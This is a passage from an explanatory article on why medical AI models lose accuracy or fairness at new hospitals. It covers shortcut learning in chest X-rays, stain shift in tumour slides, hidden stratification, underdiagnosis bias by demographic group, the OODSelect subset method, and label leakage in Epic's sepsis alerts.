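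Some of the shortcuts also worked on the other dataset. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Either could be a clue to COVID-19 if infected patients are more often men or more often too ill to stand. A model can therefore do well in external validation by using a shortcut that the two hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. That seems plausible, but the estimate is rough because nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of shortcuts and pathology to the external AUC.

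Zech and colleagues had anticipated this problem. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, so a model that treats a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia might do well almost everywhere. But it would be of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient is very ill.

Later work suggests that how people collect images matters more than how many they collect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that look for one shortcut at a time. They found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had put together, but found neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*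 (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

### Models that tie on held-out data

DeGrave and colleagues trained each model several times, with different random choices and a partly redrawn data split each time. The copies performed almost identically on held-out images, with standard deviations in AUC of 0.003 and 0.006. They differed noticeably on the other dataset, where the standard deviations were around ten times as large, at 0.05 and 0.04. Part of this gap is a ceiling effect, since scores close to 1 have little room to vary.

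D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many different models fit the training data and score on held-out data equally well, and the developer ends up with one of them by chance. The two models based on blood values A and B in the previous section are an extreme case.

Choosing the copy with the highest held-out score won't help if the copies are tied. A good result at another hospital also applies only to the copy that the researchers tested. If the vendor retrains the model on the same data with the same settings, the new version may have the same held-out accuracy and still do worse at that hospital, so repeating the external test after retraining is worth the extra work.

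### Tumour slides from five hospitals

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining stained slices of lymph node under a microscope. Camelyon17 was a competition to do this by computer, with slides from five hospitals. Its original training and test sets both included all five, so the competition could not measure how a program would perform at a hospital it was not trained on. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, rearranged 50 of the slides to make that test possible.

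The program classifies a square image of tissue, 96 by 96 pixels, by whether its centre contains any tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals, with another 33,560 squares from the same slides held out. The training set includes no squares from the other two hospitals.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a recent run of the standard baseline, a convolutional network of the same design that Zech and DeGrave used. The network classified 96.6 percent of the held-out squares correctly, compared with 78.7 percent of the squares from one new hospital and 67.3 percent from the other. Guessing would get half of them right. The error rate rose from about one in 30 to one in five at the first new hospital and one in three at the second. Newer training methods may do better, but the gap is remarkably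 large for a task in which the tissue, the disease and the question are the same everywhere.

The pneumonia shortcut cannot explain the drop in this dataset, because *WILDS* selected the squares so that half contained tumour at every hospital. Recognising the hospital therefore gives no information about the answer, and the prevalence does not change either. A plausible cause is variation in the stain, which would make this acquisition shift. All five hospitals used the same two dyes, but small differences in the dyes and in how staff applied them produced slight variations in colour, according to *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025).

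A network could still learn a narrower shortcut. The squares are balanced for each hospital but not for each slide, so a slide with an unusual tint might contain mostly tumour or mostly normal tissue. A network that learned to use the tint would also do well on the held-out squares, because they come from the same slides. The 96.6 percent is therefore a generous estimate even for new slides from the three training hospitals, and some of the apparent drop in accuracy at the other two may come from testing on new slides rather than at new hospitals.

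All 85,054 squares in the larger of the two new test sets come from just ten slides. If two or three of those slides were unusually pale, they could lower the hospital's score a lot. The difference between 78.7 and 67.3 percent may therefore be due as much to individual slides as to differences between the hospitals.

### How common and how large the drops are

The studies above can't show what usually happens, because researchers pick striking examples for papers about failure. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected studies that tested a radiology algorithm on both internal data and data from elsewhere. Of 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, and by 0.10 or more for 21 of those.

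A loss of 0.05 matters. If the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the model ranks a healthy patient above a sick one in 15 pairs out of 100 instead of 10. Just over half of the algorithms lost less than that (28 had a smaller drop and 16 had none). Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer cannot pick out the robust algorithms from a description of how researchers developed them.

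Older studies show a similar pattern. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review in which most of the externally validated studies dated from 2018 and 2019, could compare internal and external results for 77 studies. Performance was 6 percent lower on average in external tests. The drop was 10 percent or less in 60 of the studies, but the largest was 44 percent. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any one hospital, which will get a single model and may get one whose performance drops sharply.

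Both reviews may well be too optimistic. Developers who find a large drop have less reason to publish it, and Yu and colleagues list publication bias among the possible limitations. They also advise caution when a model scores higher on external data, because the same images may be in both sets or the external set may be unrepresentative. According to Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, the external images in one such study came from a public breast ultrasound collection with very straightforward examples.

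More recent studies confirm how much the results vary from one task to another:

- Prostate MRI. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cite an analysis of 5,478 examinations from 13 European centres. Models that rated the aggressiveness of cancer lost 0.05 in AUC on average when they moved to another manufacturer's scanner or another scanning protocol.
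- Parkinson's disease. Several brain imaging models in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) kept their accuracy. One went from 96.4 percent to 98.2 percent at a hospital in Jammu. Models that used recordings of the voice did worse, and the AUC of one fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on speakers from other datasets.
- Macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) pooled studies of software that looks for it in retinal photographs. Average sensitivity was 91 percent in the studies with external validation and 90 percent in those without. These are different models in different studies, so the comparison can't show that any one of them travelled well, but it gives no sign of a general collapse.

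The Parkinson's results fit the idea that a model is safest when the new hospital measures the same thing in the same way. A voice recording depends on the language and the microphone as well as the disease. But these results come from only a handful of models, and some of the near-perfect brain imaging scores deserve the same caution that Yu and colleagues recommend.

External tests have become more common, at least in some fields. The older radiology review found them in 31 percent of studies, while *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026), a review of brain imaging models, found them in 75.8 percent. Many of the tests in the brain imaging review used data from institutions in the same area or images processed in similar ways, which makes them easier than a real move to a new hospital. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues,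 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that many of the accuracies above 90 percent still came from internal tests or curated public datasets.

### Why the cause of a drop is often unclear

When a model does worse at a second hospital, the cause can be hard to identify because the patients, images and labels may all differ. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than those at NIH. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines at the bedside, while all of Indiana's were from outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's cases from radiology reports counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. A model could thus score lower at Mount Sinai because the images looked different, because the patients were sicker or because the labelling standard had changed, in which case it may be no worse at recognising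 pneumonia.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Relabeling the images would correct faulty labels, and training on images from the new scanner might help if the scanner caused the errors. Neither would do much for a group of patients on whom the model has always performed poorly. The prevalence experiment by Zech and colleagues is convincing because it changed one factor and held the others fixed, which very few transfer experiments do. Scanning the same patients on two machines, or having the same radiologists label both hospitals' images, would isolate other causes in the same way.

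A model's score can also fall on new patients from the same hospital, although researchers tend to attribute drops to a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, by Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), a model for COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76, but only 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. That drop of 0.09 is about as large as the Mount Sinai pneumonia model's drop at NIH. The second set ran almost a year longer, so the patients or the disease may have changed. A transfer experiment would be more informative if it included a second sample from the original hospital, to show how much the score varies without a change of hospital.

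These experiments also can't show whether a drop in performance harms anyone, because they use old images from patients who have already been treated. In practice a radiologist would usually see the same X-ray and could overrule the software, or could be misled by it. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors diagnose pneumonia using the patient's history and symptoms, which their models never received, as well as the image. A model with an AUC of 0.70 might do little harm in a hospital where doctors treat its output as a hint, but much more in one where they send patients home because of a negative result.

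### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Stored collections are also limited because they contain only images someone thought worth keeping. Google had reported high accuracy in earlier tests of its software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. But when Beede and colleagues (2020) studied the software's use on newly taken photographs in Thai clinics, they found that it rejected some as ungradable. In a bright room, for instance, the pupil narrows and a photograph of the back of the eye can come out too dark to read.

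A later prospective study, which followed new patients instead of reusing old images, found that the software's accuracy was good. The two results are compatible because accuracy is usually calculated from only the photographs that the software grades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic photographs 1,000 patients and the software grades 800 of them with 95 percent accuracy. Only 760 of the 1,000 patients get a correct result. The 200 whose photographs were not graded need a new photograph or an appointment with a specialist, which may be far away.

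Rejected photographs are also likely to cluster in clinics without a dark room and among patients with cataracts, which cloud the lens. A transfer experiment on stored, gradable images would exclude the patients whose photographs were rejected, and so would an accuracy figure from the clinics themselves if it left out those photographs.

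## Audits that break the average down by patient group

A model's failures on a group of patients can go unnoticed, even when those patients are in the test set, if the labels don't distinguish the group. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, known as hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle of the lung and at its edge. A model can do well on the label as a whole and still miss most tumours of one kind.

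They describe three ways to look for such groups:

- In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label every test case accordingly. This gives a figure for each group, but it is slow and can't reveal a group that nobody thought of.
- In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern and then labels only the suspicious group. This takes less work, but an auditor can easily overlook a rare group.
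- In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts the cases into clusters of similar images and compares their error rates. A person still has to work out what the images in a bad cluster have in common.

Error auditing produced the paper's most worrying example. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can kill a patient, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A radiologist reviewed a model's errors on NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked all the collapsed lung cases in the test set and found a drain in 80 percent of them. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. At a threshold that cleared half of the patients without the condition, the model missed 1 percent of the cases with a drain and 15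 percent of those without.

The model can use a chest drain as a shortcut, because a drain shows that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung. The overall AUC therefore mainly reflects performance on patients who no longer need the diagnosis. In an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, the AUC of 0.77 for patients without drains is probably more relevant. The shortcut may not explain the whole gap, because small untreated collapses are subtle and radiologists often miss them too. A model that ignored drains might also do worse on them.

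Schema completion revealed a smaller problem in a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98 percent of all 643 fractures but only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6 percent of the total but roughly a third of the misses.

The group a model fails on can be large. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a model had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11 percent of the abnormal cases, and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 percent. The disease is harder to see on an X-ray than metal, and only 60 percent of the joints with it were originally labeled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this failure fairly harmless because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

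To test individual causes, they used a collection of everyday photographs with 20 broad classes, each containing five kinds of object. Removing three-quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins by 14 points, but on marine mammals as a whole by only 4. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain photographs lowered accuracy on mountains by 17 points and on their broad class by 5.

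### Underdiagnosis by sex, age, race and insurance

An audit by age or sex needs no new labels, because hospitals already record both. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used 707,626 chest X-rays from three US collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and the NIH collection. They trained models on each collection and on all three together. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. They defined underdiagnosis as giving this label to an ill patient:

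underdiagnosis rate = ill patients whom the model labels "no finding" ÷ all ill patients in the group

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, perhaps because the test set contained few people over 80 and the NIH hospital selects its patients for research.

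Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more underdiagnosis usually had less overdiagnosis, so the models appeared to be biased towards labelling these patients healthy. If the models were simply less reliable for these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common.

More recent models show similar differences. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluates a model trained on images and text together. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

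### Whether the gaps come from the model or the data

A difference in prevalence can produce the same pattern of more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis. Suppose that 10 percent of young patients and 60 percent of old patients are ill, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A young patient with the shadow then has a 31 percent chance of being ill, and an old patient has an 86 percent chance. A model that reports these probabilities and flags patients above 50 percent will flag the old patient but not the young one. It will miss a larger share of ill patients among the young than among the old, and falsely flag a smaller share of healthy ones, even though its probabilities are correct.

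The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the share of patients labelled "no finding" who were in fact ill. This share tended to be lower for women and younger patients, even though these groups had higher underdiagnosis rates. The paper attributes this to differences in prevalence.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, argue that the study's design can't establish whether the models are biased. The groups may differ in their mix of patients, in prevalence or in how accurately they are labelled, and without knowing which, a gap between them is hard to interpret. Faulty labels can also hide a model's bias. Suppose doctors miss a disease in one in five women who have it, so the data list those women as healthy. A random split leaves the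 same error in the test data, so a model that repeats the error is scored as correct, while one that detects the disease in those women is scored as giving false positives.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) raises the related problem of confounding, where a third factor causes an apparent difference between groups. The original study had left out patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, because age and insurance were so hard to separate.

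Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues already addressed part of this criticism in the 2021 paper. They argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because a missed patient goes without treatment either way. They also accept that their labels, which programs extracted from clinical records, may reflect doctors' underdiagnosis of some groups. They think this makes further underdiagnosis by a model more worrying.

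This is a good reason to take the gaps seriously, but it doesn't explain them. The study shows that, judged by the recorded labels and with one threshold for everyone, the models cleared more ill patients in some groups than in others, but it doesn't establish that the models are worse at reading those patients' X-rays. This matters for the remedy because moving a threshold can equalise underdiagnosis, though it causes more false alarms, but it can't improve a model's ability to recognise disease.

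One way to separate the explanations is to draw a new test set in which the groups have the same prevalence and a similar mix of ages. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explores test-set resampling, among other methods, for studying differences by race and sex. Another way is to use a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) audits a foundation model, a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks, on 127,118 CheXpert images. A review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, gives the results as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average across groups, this score was about 7 percent lower for women on "no finding" and about 11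 percent lower for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. A trade-off between missed cases and false alarms explains such a gap less easily, although faulty labels still could.

### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Developers can try to close a gap between patient groups without knowing its cause. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such corrections still work when a model is used in a new setting. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients by age, sex and race, and six training methods. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the underdiagnosis rate or, for a specific disease, in the share of cases that the model missed.

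The researchers first trained models to detect disease, then froze their internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' age, sex or race from them. Models whose features predicted these attributes more accurately tended to have larger fairness gaps. For age, the correlation was 0.82 on the "no finding" label. This doesn't prove that the models used age as a shortcut, because a model can encode a patient's age without using it to detect disease.

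The corrections worked on new patients from the same source. An ordinary model for enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and several of the special training methods closed it with little loss in AUC. However, among models for "no finding", those with a smaller fairness gap tended to have a larger difference in calibration between groups, so the same predicted risk was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in every group.

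Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, models with a smaller gap between groups on the original data tended to have a larger one on the other collections. In three more, the two gaps were only weakly related. The correlation between the gaps ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race together.

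A model that is fair at one hospital can become unfair at another. In one example, a model trained on CheXpert had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men at Stanford. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. No comparison within the Stanford data could have shown this difference. Different labelling practices in Boston might account for some of the rise.

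The study suggests a way for developers who have only their own data to choose a model. Across 42 tests at other sources, models whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps between patient groups, on average, than models chosen for the smallest gap on the developers' own data. Because this is an average, a hospital would still have to check the model on its own patients.

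### Accuracy-on-the-line

Overall performance transferred much better than fairness in this study. Models with a higher AUC on data from their training source consistently tended to have a higher AUC on data from other sources. Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding pattern for accuracy "accuracy-on-the-line". When models are plotted with held-out accuracy on one axis and accuracy on data from a new source on the other, the points lie close to a rising line. Researchers usually stretch both axes near 0 and 100 percent, so that a step from 98 to 99 percent covers more distance than a step from 60 to 61.

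The pattern suggests that the model with the best held-out score is also a good choice for the new hospital, though its accuracy may still drop there. Every model could lose 15 percentage points and the results would still form a line. Many researchers have also taken the pattern as evidence that shortcuts that help at the original hospital and do harm elsewhere are rare.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question that second conclusion because a shortcut can also work at the new source, as some did in the COVID-19 X-rays. They argue that a test set with a strong accuracy-on-the-line pattern cannot reliably expose reliance on shortcuts, and that most popular test sets have this pattern.

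### How OODSelect finds a subset that reverses the trend

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, an MIT study, asked whether a rising line for a whole test set could conceal a falling one for part of it. Their method, OODSelect (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution"), works as follows for chest X-rays:

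1. Train 1,800 models to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, using collections from Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam. The models differ in their design, pretraining and settings. Measure the held-out accuracy of each.
2. Run every model on 71,433 X-rays from a new source, MIMIC-CXR. Enter the results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each X-ray, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
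3. Choose a subset size, such as 55,000. Search for the X-rays that give the lowest correlation between the models' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on the subset.
4. Calculate the correlation again with models that took no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The program therefore gives each X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce

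corr(a, b) + λ × (S − total weight)²

where a is the list of held-out accuracies, b is the list of accuracies on the weighted X-rays and S is the chosen size. The second term, whose strength is λ, penalises any departure from that size. The search uses 60 percent of the models. Another 20 percent serve to choose the best settings, and the remaining 20 percent, about 360 models, supply the final result.

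An invented example with three models and 100 X-rays shows how a reversal can hide in the total:

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Correct on 70 ordinary X-rays | Correct on 30 selected X-rays | Correct on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 65 | 27 | 92 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 28 | 88 |
| C | 86% | 55 | 29 | 84 |

On all 100 X-rays, the models rank in the same order as on the held-out data. On the 30 selected ones, the order is reversed and the correlation with held-out accuracy is −1, but model A still classifies 90 percent of them correctly.

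For the real chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the total. The paper's appendix gives a weaker value of −0.46 for that size. It also compares OODSelect's subsets with random ones and with the X-rays that the most models got wrong:

| X-rays in the subset | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
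| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The random subsets show that a smaller sample alone doesn't reverse the trend. The most-misclassified subsets test whether OODSelect merely collects difficult or wrongly labelled images. At 30,000 and 55,000 X-rays, it clearly doesn't. At 10,000, the most-misclassified images also have a negative correlation, though a much weaker one, so difficulty may partly explain the result for smaller subsets.

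Models of similar design might also share the same quirks, which would make step 4 too easy. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test using different network families for the search and the final check. The correlation changed in strength but remained negative. Vision-language models not trained for the task showed no reversal, with a correlation of 0.94 on the chest X-ray subset. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as a sign of robustness, because the models' original training data may have included all the collections or none of them.

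### What a negative correlation means

A negative correlation across models doesn't mean low accuracy on the subset, as model A in the invented example shows. It also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose there, because it reflects how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If one model beats another by one percentage point on all 71,433 X-rays but is one point worse on the subset of 55,000, it must be almost eight points better on the remaining 16,433. The correlation could be just as negative if the loss on the subset were only a tenth of a point, which few clinicians would care about.

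Jarvis's article for the university's press office, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, goes further than the study's result. It quotes the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model" for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, from 6 percent in a collection of sketches to 75 percent for the chest X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 leaves 91 percent of the variation between models unexplained, and even −0.60 leaves 64 percent, so the model that did best on the held-out data could have almost any rank on such a subset. The claim is more plausible for the subset of 30,000 X-rays, about 42 percent of the total, where the correlation was −0.99.

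Rank correlation is the better measure for a claim about the best and worst models because it uses only their order. On the chest X-rays it supports the reversal, at −0.32 with 55,000 images and −0.99 with 30,000. It doesn't support a reversal at one of the two new hospitals in the tumour-slide data, where the ordinary correlation on 60,000 squares was −0.62 but the rank correlation was +0.28. A few extreme models probably produced the negative figure, and for most of the others the order didn't reverse.

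It is also hard to say which patients are in the chest X-ray subset. The share of normal X-rays is almost the same as in the full set (39 and 38 percent), so prevalence doesn't explain the reversal. The subset shows statistically significant differences in sex, race, some conditions of the lining around the lungs and the presence of medical devices, but with tens of thousands of images, even small differences are significant. OODSelect chose these X-rays for how the models performed on them, and a radiologist couldn't tell whether a new image belonged with them.

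The study establishes that a strong overall correlation is poor evidence that the model with the best held-out score is best for every kind of patient. The preprint says the positive correlation "is often" produced by averaging over different kinds of cases. The abstract of the conference version, by Salaudeen and colleagues, says only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better because the size of the subsets varied so much across collections.

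### Automatic searches for failing groups

OODSelect needs hundreds of models, but a hospital usually has only one. Methods for a single model look for clusters of similar cases with a high error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, k-means, which divides cases into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each case to the nearest cluster centre. They applied it to the model's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few.

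The researchers already knew some of the failing groups, so they could check the clustering results against them. Among the collapsed-lung cases, 17 percent of those in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. Anyone looking through the two sets of images would probably have noticed the difference. Clustering largely failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Worn joints made up 12 percent of one cluster and 8 percent of the other, although the model did much worse on them than on other abnormalities. Clustering can separate only groups that already differ in the model's features.

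Later methods build on the same idea. GEORGE clusters the features within each class and then trains a new model to do well on the worst cluster. Domino forms clusters from the model's errors as well as the image features, and suggests a written description of each. Such descriptions need checking. When Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe their subsets, the results were inconsistent, and one suggested description for a collection of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic".

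Testing many groups also produces false alarms, as in the earlier example of 50 small groups. The two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic categories and three insurance types in the underdiagnosis study combine into 180 possible groups, and about nine of them would fail a test at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each group to about 0.03 percent.

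The stricter threshold makes real failures harder to detect. If the model is right 80 percent of the time instead of 94 for a group of 50 patients, an ordinary one-sided test would detect the problem about 90 percent of the time, but the corrected test only about 42 percent. Auditors could instead search for suspicious groups in one half of the data and test only those groups in the other half. Of nine false alarms in the first half, fewer than one would typically be flagged again in the second. But each half has fewer patients per group, so this method also works best for groups that aren't very small.

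### Training for the worst group

Once developers know which group fails, they can train the model differently. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

choose the model with the smallest value of max(error in group 1, error in group 2, …)

GroupDRO, one of the methods in the study by Yang and colleagues, does this by giving more weight during training to groups with high error. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the model was right for 96 percent of the patients without a chest drain and 56 percent of those with one. Suppose a second model is right for 88 percent of both groups. Ordinary training would lead to the first model, which makes 600 errors in total, and worst-group training would lead to the second, which makes 1,200. With the second model, errors among patients with a drain fall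 from 220 to 60, but errors among everyone else rise from 380 to 1,140. Whether the second model is better depends on how much harm the errors in each group do.

Real trade-offs can be much milder. In Yang and colleagues' tests on patients from the same source, GroupDRO closed the gap between groups in detecting enlarged hearts while the AUC stayed about the same. But they warn of "leveling down", where a method makes groups more equal by making the model worse for those it served well. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that showing a model more examples of a failing group can make it worse on others.

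GroupDRO also requires a group label for every training patient, so it can't directly protect a group that nobody has identified. A model that treats the labeled groups equally on data from its original source may not do so on data from new sources. DANN had the smallest average fairness gap at new sources. It trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the model's features, and trains the model to make that prediction fail. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals continuously monitor results for each group after deployment, whichever method the developer used.

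## Validations of sepsis and deterioration alerts in the hospitals that use them

An X-ray model gives one result per image, but a sepsis alert recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, sometimes for weeks, from a record that doctors and nurses are still filling in. Researchers testing an alert must decide what counts as sepsis, when it began, which of a patient's hundreds of scores to use and which patients to leave out. These decisions can change the test's result as much as moving the model to another hospital. Epic Systems' two sepsis models are good examples because several groups have tested them in different ways.

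### The first Epic model at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan, which had not helped develop it. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and reports an AUC of 0.63.

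With an alert threshold of 6, the paper's figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the septic patients, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Its accuracy was 80 percent, whereas software that never raised an alert would have been right about 35,903 of the 38,455 hospitalisations, or 93 percent.

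Some of the 843 correct alerts were also of little use because staff were already treating the patient. Only 183 were for patients who did not get timely antibiotics, which is one in 38 of all the patients with an alert.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said that their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67 percent of septic patients already missed, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Michigan's own operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which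 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

Epic's better argument was that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Sepsis is deadly enough that a hospital might accept 38 evaluations for each such patient, as long as staff still took the alerts seriously after so many false ones.

### Treatment data that leak into the prediction

The University of Michigan's article on the study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, gives two reasons why the study's figure differs from Epic's. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Such a difference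 in labelling is a form of concept shift.

Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The order raises the score and triggers an alert, and an hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert only with the criteria counts this as a correct early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert appeared. This problem is called label leakage.

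Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much it matters. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-off times:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
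| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85 percent of hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of all hospitalisations, so before treatment began, a patient with an alert was hardly more likely to have sepsis than any other patient.

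Leakage probably explains only part of the last drop, from 0.62 to 0.47, because the record also contains less information earlier in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out treatment orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 came from predicting earlier, the same effect would explain more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Whatever the cause of the drop, version 1 gave Michigan's doctors no useful warning before they acted.

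### Hospitals where version 1 did worst

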